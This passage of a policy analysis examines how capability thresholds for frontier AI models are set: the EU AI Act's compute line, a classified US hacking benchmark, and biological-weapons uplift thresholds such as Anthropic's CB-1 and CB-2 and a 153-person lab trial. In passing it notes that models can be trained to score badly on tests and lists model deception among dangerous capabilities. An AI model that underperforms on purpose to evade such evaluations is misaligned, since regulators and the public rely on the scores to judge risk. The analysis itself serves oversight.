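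| 10<sup>25</sup> or less | In by definition, but the developer need not notify | Out, unless the Commission designates it |

The lower left cell is a gap. A sparse or distilled model could match the best models with fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and Article 51 would then cover it. But under the Commission's guidelines, a developer has to notify the Commission only if its model exceeds that number or is a large enough modification of a model that already has high-impact capabilities. Until the Commission adopts other tests, officials have to find such a model themselves.

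The upper right cell has probably grown faster. A model can now exceed the European line and still be far from the best. The largest training runs of late 2023 used about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, five times the line. If the largest run has since grown by a factor of 4.6 a year, as in Epoch AI's main scenario, it reached about 4.9 × 10<sup>27</sup> by late 2026, roughly 500 times the line.

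### How negotiators arrived at 10^25

The AI Act originally regulated AI systems according to their use and made the system's provider mainly responsible. CERRE (2025), a think tank in Brussels, says lawmakers added separate rules for models after ChatGPT and similar products appeared during the negotiations. It regards the "unidimensional quantitative thresholds" in these rules as a significant departure from the Act's original approach, which tried not to favour or penalise any particular technology.

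Negotiators disagreed most over whether the developers of these models should have binding duties at all. In November 2023, the French, German and Italian governments, fearing that regulation would hold back European companies, proposed in a joint paper that developers should follow codes of conduct instead. The French start-up Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha, which were developing such models, also lobbied against binding rules. The European Parliament insisted on them. In December the negotiators agreed on light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for those with systemic risk. A threshold suited this compromise because it confined the heavier duties to what the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* calls "a handful of companies".

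The reason for setting the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> in particular is harder to establish. Recital 111 describes training compute as one of the relevant approximations for capability and calls the figure an "initial threshold", but it gives no derivation. The Commission explains that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models. That fits the size of the training runs at the time, but those sizes did little to determine the number, since American officials had the same information a few weeks earlier and chose a threshold ten times higher. Both governments had measured the frontier adequately but wanted different things from the rule, so the American threshold excluded every existing model while the European one included the largest.

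The European Commission also estimated that a training run of this size costs tens of millions of euros, which would keep small developers out of the category. Clark's 2024 method, applied to a tenth of the operations, gives only about $10 million. Computing prices also tend to fall, so if the threshold was meant to protect small companies, it will protect fewer of them each year.

Much of the technical work came after the political agreement of December 2023. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, had supported the legislators since 2020 and may have advised them on the 10^25 threshold. But its study of compute, generality, capabilities and systemic risk under the new rules began only after the agreement, according to a later report for the Centre. One of the study's clear conclusions was that more research was needed.

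### A smaller number that the Commission did move

The Commission's reasoning is easier to follow for another threshold, which separates general-purpose models from all others. The Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform a wide range of tasks, without giving a number of operations. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that a draft of the guidelines proposed 10<sup>22</sup> operations as an indication, and that the final text raised this to 10<sup>23</sup>.

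The Commission explains the tenfold rise in the threshold in a footnote to its guidelines. The draft had relied on examples of models trained with fewer than 10<sup>23</sup> operations, which academic groups and research non-profits had built only for research. The Commission decided that these models were "unrepresentative of models that should be in scope". Officials had changed their minds about whose models ought to count, not found an error in how the models were measured.

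Under the preamble, a model counts as general if it has at least a billion parameters and its developer trained it on "a large amount of data". By the formula 6*ND*, a model with a billion parameters reaches 10<sup>22</sup> operations after about 1.7 trillion tokens and 10<sup>23</sup> after about 17 trillion. So the Commission was in effect choosing how much data counts as "large".

This threshold is weaker than the one for systemic risk, and the guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech is not a general-purpose model even if its training took 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and a surprisingly versatile model can qualify with fewer than 10<sup>23</sup>. Misclassifying a model also matters less here, because the duties are lighter.

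### What the Joint Research Centre's experts proposed

From September 2024 to June 2025, the Joint Research Centre ran a pool of 15 outside experts, who produced six studies. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) offers the most direct alternative to counting operations. It proposes testing models on a set of benchmarks and combining the results into a single score.

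To weight the benchmarks, they use principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the few combinations of test scores that account for most of the differences between models. In earlier research they cite, three combinations accounted for 97% of the variation. Their worked example uses more than 30 models and four benchmarks, covering general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. A model has high-impact capabilities if its combined score reaches that of a chosen reference model. Models that do badly on individual benchmarks need not be tested on the rest, which saves effort.

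This would fill the gap for efficient models, because a model trained with few operations would still be scored on its performance. But the weights reflect how models differ, not which differences matter for public safety. If models varied greatly in mathematics and only slightly in biology, the method could give mathematics a large weight even if biology was the greater worry. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmarks have to suit the purpose and that nobody has fully shown how to interpret the combined score. They add that simple criteria for choosing benchmarks, such as the number of citations, can be arbitrary and open to cherry-picking.

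The choice of reference model matters even more. A model that scores 70 is in the category if the reference model scores 65 and out if the reference scores 75. Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as their example, but they leave the real choice to the enforcement authority, based on "legal, policy and risk considerations". GPT-4o was more than a year old by then and GPT-5 had overtaken it, so calling it "most advanced" would have been generous. The method works with any reference model, which is convenient for a regulator but means that the choice cannot be made on statistical grounds.

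The study recommends revising the benchmarks, the threshold and the reference model every six months. Revision is needed because benchmarks can turn out to be flawed. SWE-bench Verified, one of those the study suggested for a fuller version, was rated as flawed by Epoch AI in September 2026. Companies would also have a reason to score badly on purpose, since a low score would spare them the heavier duties, and the study proposes ways to discourage this.

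Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, keep the count of operations but want regular reviews and a procedure for adjusting the line. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, they recommend raising it to 10<sup>26</sup>, which would match the three American state laws. If the largest training run grows by a factor of 4.6 a year, this tenfold increase would offset only about 18 months of growth.

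None of these studies binds the Commission. The editors stress that the studies represent the experts' own opinions and that there is no clear scientific consensus yet.

### The dispute over an update

The drafters of the safety chapter in the Code of Practice, which describes how developers can fulfil their duties, assumed that the systemic risk obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they based this on the definition, which refers to the most advanced models. The assumption doesn't necessarily conflict with a forecast of a hundred or more models above the line, because a provider can have many models. It does conflict with the 10^25 threshold if dozens of companies can afford to exceed it.

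Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April 2026 experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the line. He expected tens of models to exceed it in the following months. The Commission had not committed to a change. It had earlier said publicly that it was monitoring developments and "may" update the number or add thresholds.

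The governments cannot make this change on their own. Article 51 provides for a delegated act, by which the Commission itself amends part of a law. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments, can object to a delegated act but cannot write one. Article 51 requires the Commission to adopt such acts when they are necessary for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art, but the Commission also judges when they are necessary.

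On 27 July 2026, the consolidated text of the Act still set the line at 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Neither a delegated act nor the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, had changed it, and the Center for Data Innovation gave the same figure about a month later. But the consequences of being in the category became more serious on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the powers listed in its notice *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Commission can demand access to a model, require safeguards, order a recall and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, although it prefers to begin with technical discussions.

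Unlike American legislators, the Commission doesn't have to decide whether an update should raise or lower the threshold, because the Act defines the category by the most advanced models and the threshold is meant to follow them. As long as the largest training runs keep growing, that means raising it. Anyone who wants a lower threshold, so that it keeps covering a particular dangerous ability, disagrees with the definition in Article 3, which only the EU's legislators can change.

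The EU has good reasons to hesitate before raising the line. Companies plan large training runs far ahead and need to know which rules will apply. A higher line would also exempt models that are no less dangerous than before, and officials might miss some that still deserved attention.

### Does the mixture work?

The best argument for the European design is that its parts can correct one another. Developers can use the number to judge early whether the rules are likely to apply to them. They can object if a harmless model exceeds it, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below it. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that exceeding the line is sufficient but not necessary for a model to enter the European category, whereas exceeding Biden's interim number was both. Even the Center for Data Innovation, which criticises all the current definitions,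 approves of the EU's relative definition and the Commission's power to amend the thresholds.

However, the design corrects false alarms more reliably than misses. A developer whose harmless model is above the line knows the model well and has a financial reason to object, while a developer whose dangerous model is below the line has no duty to report it and good reason to keep quiet. This difference strengthens the case for a low line at the first stage. An outdated number may even be a better first filter than an updated one, if the second stage works.

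The second stage wasn't designed to handle many models, as Article 52 allows a model to leave the category "exceptionally". If a hundred models exceed the threshold and fifteen are among the most advanced, the other eighty-five need an exception. Each would require its own file, evidence and reasoned decision, and a small company might accept the duties because objecting costs too much. One delegated act raising the threshold could replace most of those decisions. By leaving the threshold unchanged, the Commission moves the choice of which models belong in the category from a public rule to private correspondence with individual developers.

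Critics who say that the number hides a discretionary choice are therefore right about two decisions: how far behind the best models a model must be to avoid the classification, and when the line should move. They are less persuasive about designation, because the Act openly gives that choice to the Commission and lets a developer contest the result. The Commission must also give reasons for refusing a developer's request, but not for leaving the line where it is.

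The Commission could remove much of the uncertainty without any new science by publishing the gap it uses. It could announce, for example, that a model more than ten points or nine months behind the best will normally leave the category. Someone would still have to choose that figure, but developers could predict the outcome and governments could argue about the figure directly.

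## The United States government's classified threshold

The European Commission's test is public, although the Commission hasn't said how far a model may trail the best ones and still count as one of them. In the United States, federal officials have classified the threshold. Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs them to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and designate models above a certain level as "covered frontier models". The order has no equivalent test for other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

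### What the order provides

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave three departments 60 days to create a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for developers. It does not specify a score or list any tasks. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects secret government systems, makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. This could mean choosing the threshold or deciding whether a particular model exceeds it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) concludes that the Director does both, and objects that no outsider can catch the errors.

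Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is developing qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities use covered models for defence where appropriate, since defenders as well as attackers can use such models to find software flaws.

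The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. According to Just Security, the president couldn't lawfully have imposed licensing without statutory authority anyway. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer that thinks the NSA misjudged its model cannot sue under the order alone.

### From 90 days to 30

Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the order on 21 May but put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects". *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) says he reportedly did so after calls from his former AI czar David Sacks and other technology leaders. The draft would have given the government 90 days with each model. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes the cut to 30 days as a compromise between officials worried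 about national security and officials opposed to regulation. Sean Cooksey of the lobbying firm BGR calls it a minor win for the industry and Sacks in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), but notes that the government still sets the standard for which models are covered. Sacks defended the order against fears of an "FDA for AI", a regulator that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. He said the order expressly forbids new licensing, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026).

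The length of the review should affect where the threshold goes. Suppose a 90-day delay does an amount of harm *F*, and failing to review a dangerous model does 99*F*. By the earlier rule, officials should review any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. If a 30-day review does a third as much harm and protects the public equally well, the cut-off falls to about 0.3%, so they should review more models. If the shorter review also prevents only a third as much harm from dangerous models, the cut-off stays at 1%. Experience with actual reviews could show which case is more realistic. But the number of days was a compromise, and outsiders don't know whether the NSA considered it when setting the threshold.

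The industry had reason to care about the difference between 90 days and 30, because a developer that waited while its competitors didn't could lose much of its lead. At the pace of the year to October 2026, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by roughly four points in 90 days and 1.4 in 30. The delay may be shorter in practice, since the government can examine a model while the developer finishes its own tests.

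### What is known about the framework

On 3 August a White House official said that the framework had been complete by its deadline (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. According to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026), the framework itself isn't classified, but the White House wouldn't disclose its contents. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. On 4 August officials went through the framework with invited companies, and most of what outsiders know comes from people who were briefed on that meeting.

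Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, was told that these capabilities are cybersecurity and hacking, and that companies and the White House might interpret the phrase differently. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have models that qualify, while SpaceX and Meta might not.

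If these reports are right, outsiders cannot tell whether the threshold moves. The order's text would allow a fixed level of hacking ability, which more and more companies would reach. But "state-of-the-art" suggests a comparison with the best models, which would keep the group small. Earlier figures put the best open-weight model six or seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. With that lag, if the threshold were fixed at the level of the best models in April 2026, an open-weight model would have reached it by about October or November, but it would still have failed a test that required it to match the current leaders.

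Because the threshold is classified, commentators have had to supply their own descriptions of the models it covers. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes them using the British summit definition, which compares general capabilities. That definition could be a poor guide to a test of hacking, since a model might be the best at hacking without being the best at anything else.

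The exemption for open-weight models is the clearest sign that benchmarks alone don't determine which models are reviewed. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports the exemption, citing three people familiar with the policy, and adds that such models don't yet offer the same advanced capabilities as the top American ones. If that is why they are exempt, the exemption is unnecessary, because a weaker model would fall below the threshold anyway. The exemption makes a difference only when an open-weight model meets the threshold, and review before release is especially valuable then because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

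Officials may have had other reasons, based on industrial policy and practicality. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. A Chinese company would also be unlikely to volunteer its model to an American intelligence agency, so exempting Chinese models may make little practical difference. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials also told companies they might extend the framework to open-weight models.

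The government has begun to use the process. In early September, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said the company had submitted Astra and called the review "productive". OpenAI also rates the model's cyber capabilities under its own safety framework. Altman's statement doesn't reveal whether the NSA designated the model. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* explains that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and the right was calling for publication by early September.

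In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the covered models as unknown. On 3 December the White House announced dates for a separate AI accord with six companies. The milestones reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* concern auditors, board committees and internal controls. The framework apparently remained unpublished.

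### A rigorous test that nobody can check

Suppose the NSA gives a model 100 hacking tasks in a sealed network, repeats each one ten times and has two teams score the results independently. The model reliably completes 62. This could be an excellent measurement, but officials would still have to decide whether to set the threshold at 60 or 70, weighing the harm from attacks against the drawbacks of delay and perhaps the fear of falling behind China. Outsiders who see neither the score nor the threshold cannot check the score, argue about the threshold or find out which of these concerns determined it.

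The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls a government benchmark a sturdier foundation for review than Biden's 2023 order, because it can measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. A hacking score is probably a better guide to harm than a count of operations, but the benchmark can't show whether the threshold is set where the danger begins. Biden's order had the advantage that critics could see its threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which was crude, and point out its weaknesses.

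Even the score can be disputed. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations considers the definition of a covered model the hardest part of the order to carry out, and points out that frontier systems have no fixed ceiling on their capabilities. Their behaviour changes with further training, the software around them and the setting in which people use them. A developer whose own tests give a different result would therefore need to know what tools the NSA's testers used. The order lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company may learn more than the public does but has no right to that information.

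### The case for secrecy

There are good reasons to hide the tasks. If developers knew them, they could train a model to do well or badly on them, and the score would no longer reflect its general ability. Publishing a realistic task might also expose an unrepaired software flaw or reveal which attacks the NSA can carry out or detect.

A column in Semafor defends broader secrecy. It accepts that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods, but argues that the science of AI safety is too immature for anyone to certify a model as safe. On this view, the framework's real use is to give the government a head start with new capabilities for attack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. Fortune (2026) quotes the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation, which takes the opposite view and calls the framework a rulebook for keeping companies from endangering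 the public.

One side wants the threshold to provide a head start, so it should cover models that intelligence agencies would learn something from, and the public has little need to know where it lies. The other side wants it to protect the public, which means it should cover models that could do serious harm, and people have an interest in knowing how much risk officials accept on their behalf. The order's purpose section mentions both innovation and security, so it doesn't settle which use comes first.

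Cairncross gave another reason for avoiding formal rules, saying that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it was adopted. That is a reason to let officials change the threshold quickly, but not to hide it, since an agency can publish a new threshold the day it takes effect.

### Publishing the threshold but not the tests

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes making the thresholds public and keeping the methods of assessment classified, as export-control rules have long done. She wants the government to publish the kinds of capability that trigger a designation, the standard of evidence and how the NSA Director decides. She also wants developers to be able to predict before training ends whether they will face a review. For that purpose, she would accept a count of operations as a first screen, but not as a definition of risk.

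To achieve this, the government would have to describe the ability itself, because a developer could learn almost nothing from a bare score such as "70 points on a secret test". It could, for example, describe the ability as breaking into a company network that has ordinary commercial defences, without human help, in at least one of ten attempts. A developer could then build its own version of the test. The two versions would sometimes give different results for borderline models, but the order already lets a developer ask the NSA.

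Publishing the threshold might tempt companies to keep a model just below it, but as long as the framework is voluntary, a company can avoid review by not taking part. Secrecy may even reduce participation. Semafor reported in August on a concern that firms that officials haven't briefed might not opt in to a framework they know so little about.

The Federation of American Scientists would keep the benchmarks classified but bring in outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already do classified work and don't depend on the developers' money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The assessors could catch a bad measurement, but unless the government also published the threshold, the public wouldn't know how much risk officials had chosen to accept.

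### Benchmark or discretion?

Critics who suspect that officials decide case by case have some evidence. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. De Mooy says the shutdown lasted nineteen days. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and it reportedly got permission for a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress concludes that the framework is voluntary "in name only". Industry executives told Ramkumar that bypassing the review would be risky.

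However, these events happened before the framework was complete, and the controls on Anthropic relied on a different legal power. They show that officials were willing to hold back a model without published criteria, but not how the NSA has applied its benchmark since. The Center for American Progress acknowledges that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, though it distrusts an administration that was already fighting Anthropic in court.

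Better evidence would start with the date the NSA set the threshold. Suppose that three companies' best models score 80, 75 and 71, and two others score 64 and 60. Officials who saw these results first could put the threshold anywhere from 65 to 71 to cover exactly the first three. Every designation would then follow the benchmark, even though officials had in effect picked the companies. The NSA could guard against this suspicion without revealing the threshold by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the document that contains it. An inspector who later saw the document could use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had changed it.

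Someone with a security clearance, such as an inspector general or the staff of a congressional committee, would also have to compare the scores with the decisions. If officials designated a model that scored below the threshold, or didn't designate one that scored above it, they should have a written reason that would apply to any other company in the same position. The annual figures De Mooy wants, on how many models the government reviewed, for how long and with what outcome, would show whether reviews end on time, but without the scores they couldn't show what the designations were based on.

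Even if designations matched scores perfectly, officials would still have discretion over who gets early access. De Mooy puts the number of approved organisations at roughly 100, with no published criteria for choosing them. Testing the model cannot show which bank or hospital deserves it first. The Federation of American Scientists wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria based on what an organisation does, so that a refused company could at least see which requirement it had not met.

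## Biological weapons: when does help from a model count as dangerous?

Testing under Executive Order 14409 covers only hacking. For biological weapons, the developer usually defines what counts as a dangerous model, runs the tests and decides whether its own model meets the definition.

The phrase "dangerous capability" came into wide use through *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. The paper lists nine such capabilities, including cyberattack, deception and weapons acquisition. The weapons entry includes a model that could give actionable instructions for a biological weapon, or "significantly assist" with discoveries that make new weapons possible. As a rule of thumb, the paper treats a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to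 cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it pursues harmful goals of its own.

If testers assume misuse, they don't have to guess how many people want to build a weapon. But "sufficient" is a much stricter standard than "significantly assist". No chatbot is sufficient by itself, because someone still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Even a good textbook, though, may significantly assist them.

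### What a definition has to specify

A usable definition has to specify whose ability the model raises, by how much and above what baseline, which safeguards are on, and what defences the world has.

A patient explanation of basic technique may greatly improve a beginner's chances of success but be no use to a virologist, who could benefit instead from advice on a subtle design problem that wouldn't help the beginner. The assessment also depends on whether the model is compared with the internet, an older model or a human expert, since the same model can look dangerous against one baseline and harmless against another.

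Safeguards matter because a developer can offer the same model with or without filters that block dangerous requests. Shevlane and colleagues recommend testing both versions. A test without filters shows what a thief could do with a stolen copy, and a test with them shows what an ordinary customer could do.

How dangerous a model's help is also depends on defences outside the model. Help with spreading a disease, for instance, is less dangerous where doctors have a vaccine and can distribute it quickly. Shevlane and colleagues warn that society may be less resilient to powerful AI than people expect.

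### A trial with 153 beginners

Most earlier public studies tested written plans and knowledge, not laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of what beginners can do in a laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and language models, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

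From June to August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together model producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus, and nobody taught the participants laboratory technique. The AI models were the leading ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters off. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

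The preregistered main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with a model did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without one (6.6%). Two more successes in the first group would have put it ahead. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if models had doubled the odds of success.

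Other results favoured the models slightly. The model group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with a model and 55.3% without. This difference just missed the usual standard of statistical significance among all participants (*P* = 0.059), but met it among the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions, where the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (*P* = 0.025). Counting everyone is the safer way to show that the model caused the difference, because it preserves the random assignment. But the participants who persisted may better represent a determined attacker, so even here the analyst has to choose whose ability matters.

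After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI help multiplies a beginner's chance of completing a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence.)

### One interval, two verdicts

A ratio of 1 means no effect, so the interval from 0.74 to 2.62 is consistent with a modest hindrance, no effect, or a more than twofold improvement.

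One regulator might restrict a model only after evidence shows that it helps beginners. Because the interval isn't entirely above 1, this regulator would leave the model unrestricted. Another might restrict every model until evidence rules out a doubling of success. Because the interval isn't entirely below 2 either, this regulator would keep the model restricted. Both would be reading the study correctly, but they disagree about who bears the burden of proof.

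If the second regulator worried only about a tripling, the model would pass, because the interval ends below 3. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much uplift for novices is meaningful. They can estimate the uplift, but someone else has to decide how much is acceptable.

Replacing the verdict with a probability only partly helps. The pooled analysis gives an 85.5% probability that models help at all. If the uncertainty is roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the probability of more than a doubling is about 13%. Under the earlier cut-off rule, a regulator with a 10% cut-off would then act, but one with a 20% cut-off would not.

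The amount of help also needs a unit. In the cell-growing task, success rose by a factor of about 1.25, or 13 or 14 more successes per hundred people. Multiplying the 6.6% success rate for the core sequence by 1.42 would add fewer than three per hundred. The effect on the core sequence would therefore be larger as a ratio but smaller in the number of additional capable people.

The trial could overestimate or underestimate what real attackers could do with a model's help. Participants were given a working laboratory and materials, and they never had to combine the separate tasks into a complete project. But they had only eight weeks, and many used the models timidly. Two in five never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate, partly because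 models and people's skill in using them keep improving.

### Precaution before the evidence

In May 2025, a month before the trial began, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, with its "ASL-3" protections, a stricter set of measures against misuse and theft. Anthropic said it had not determined whether the model had definitively passed the threshold that requires them. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed a release under the ordinary protections only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from that threshold. A model close to the threshold therefore needed the stricter protections even if nobody had shown that it had passed.

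OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025. As a precaution, it treated its new ChatGPT agent as "High" in biological capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the original idea as a promise to add safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of capability. By mid-2025 both companies were adding safeguards because they couldn't rule out that a model had the capability. This moves the burden of proof from those who fear the model to those who want to release it without extra protection.

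The trial doesn't show that either company was wrong. Its result for beginners was compatible with both no help and a lot of help, and precautions are meant for that kind of doubt. The burden was also fairly small here, since filters that occasionally block a legitimate biology question are much less restrictive than withholding the model.

### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on tests of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, defines the two thresholds the company now uses for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain known types of weapon and use them. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can "functionally substitute" for the experts whose scarcity is the main obstacle to developing new types.

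| What to specify | Trial by Hong and colleagues | CB-1 | CB-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose ability | Beginners | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | A well-resourced team |
| Compared with what | The internet without AI tools | Not stated | Having to recruit a world-leading specialist |
| How much help | Measured, without a pass mark | "Significantly help" | Replace the specialist throughout the project |
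| Safeguards | Off | Off in the tests | Off in the tests |
| Society's defences | Not studied | Not stated, beyond "serious potential" for catastrophe | Not stated, beyond "potential" for catastrophe |

Anthropic also applied a different burden of proof to each threshold. It assigned Mythos 5 to CB-1 by default, "without compelling evidence to the contrary". For CB-2, it described the model as near the threshold, set out evidence on both sides and concluded that the model had not crossed it. If Anthropic had assigned the model to every category it could not rule out, Mythos 5 would probably have been in both.

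The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from an exercise in protecting crops against an imaginary engineered disease. Six biologists, three generalists and three specialists in plant disease, each had a partner skilled in using language models and 16 hours to design a strategy. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

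However, the exercise had only six teams. If all the teams were equally good, generalists would take the top two places by chance in one out of five such exercises. Every team had the model, so the exercise doesn't show how far ahead the specialists would have been without it.

However, Anthropic found that the model was good at recombining published knowledge but rarely produced ideas that reviewers thought were new. It also had poor strategic judgement, and sometimes carried out plans after detecting flaws in them. In a separate trial, five teams used it to plan catastrophic scenarios, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic added that models tend to do worse in real work than on well-defined tests, and that it could not check whether the model's biological designs would work.

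This explains how Anthropic could write that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" and still judge that it had not crossed CB-2. The model can speed up the work of a strong team, whose members have judgement and ideas and can correct its mistakes, but it can't replace such people in a team that lacks them. A model crosses CB-2 only if it can replace them, so even one that greatly improves an expert team's chances can fall below the threshold.

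A model can also increase the danger without replacing a specialist, by helping experts work faster. Suppose an expert team has a 10% chance of success per attempt and time for one attempt. If a model doubles the team's speed, the team can try twice, and its chance of succeeding at least once nearly doubles to 19%, assuming the attempts are independent.

### A threshold that moved

Anthropic had changed the definition of CB-2 two weeks earlier. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the previous wording was about assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". If that summary is accurate, the old wording fits Anthropic's finding about uplift for well-resourced actors much better than the new wording. Mythos 5 stayed below the CB-2 threshold in June, but the same test results might have put it over the threshold under the wording used in May.

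Anthropic (2026) explained that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern". This has some merit, because nearly every good scientific tool assists expert teams, so a threshold based on assistance might cover models that add little to the danger. The new wording names a specific obstacle instead. But the blogger Zvi argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach and is based on the assumption that a shortage of top specialists is the only bottleneck that counts. He also objects that Anthropic calls the change a revision in its policy but a clarification in one of its system cards. The change probably alters which models meet the threshold, which a clarification would not do.

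The dispute had limited immediate consequences. Anthropic gave the unrestricted Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. It released the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5, with new filters on advanced biology, even though it had judged that CB-2 didn't apply. The company says it may analyse a threshold in less detail once the relevant protections are in place. That is reasonable as long as the protections stay, but if commercial pressure led Anthropic to reconsider them, people would want to know whether the threshold required them.

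Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, six weeks after the revision. The verdicts have stayed the same. Anthropic put Claude Opus 5 in CB-1 but not CB-2 in July, and did the same for Mythos 5.1 in September, "with some uncertainty".

*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, written by outside reviewers, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but criticises how Anthropic reached that conclusion. Anthropic relied on the subjective judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts, and there was no sign that any independent organisation had checked the biological findings. The review also estimates that the human competitors in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources, so the test may have understated what the model could do. An independent review could catch such mistakes, but reviewers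 who apply CB-2 as written still accept Anthropic's choice of threshold.

### Compared with what is already available

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to the risk that already exists. Anthropic uses this idea when discussing hostile governments. It thinks they might have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unrestricted abilities if they made a determined attempt, for instance by stealing the model, but it does not judge this risk to be higher than for other models already on the market. In the same discussion, it calls the overall risk of catastrophe from new weapons low, but higher than for any of its previous models.

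Comparing a model with its rivals is useful for deciding whether to withhold it. If an equally helpful rival is freely available, withholding the model may not protect anyone. This argument is weaker if the rival has better safeguards or its developer might withdraw it. It also becomes circular when two companies each cite the other's model as the baseline.

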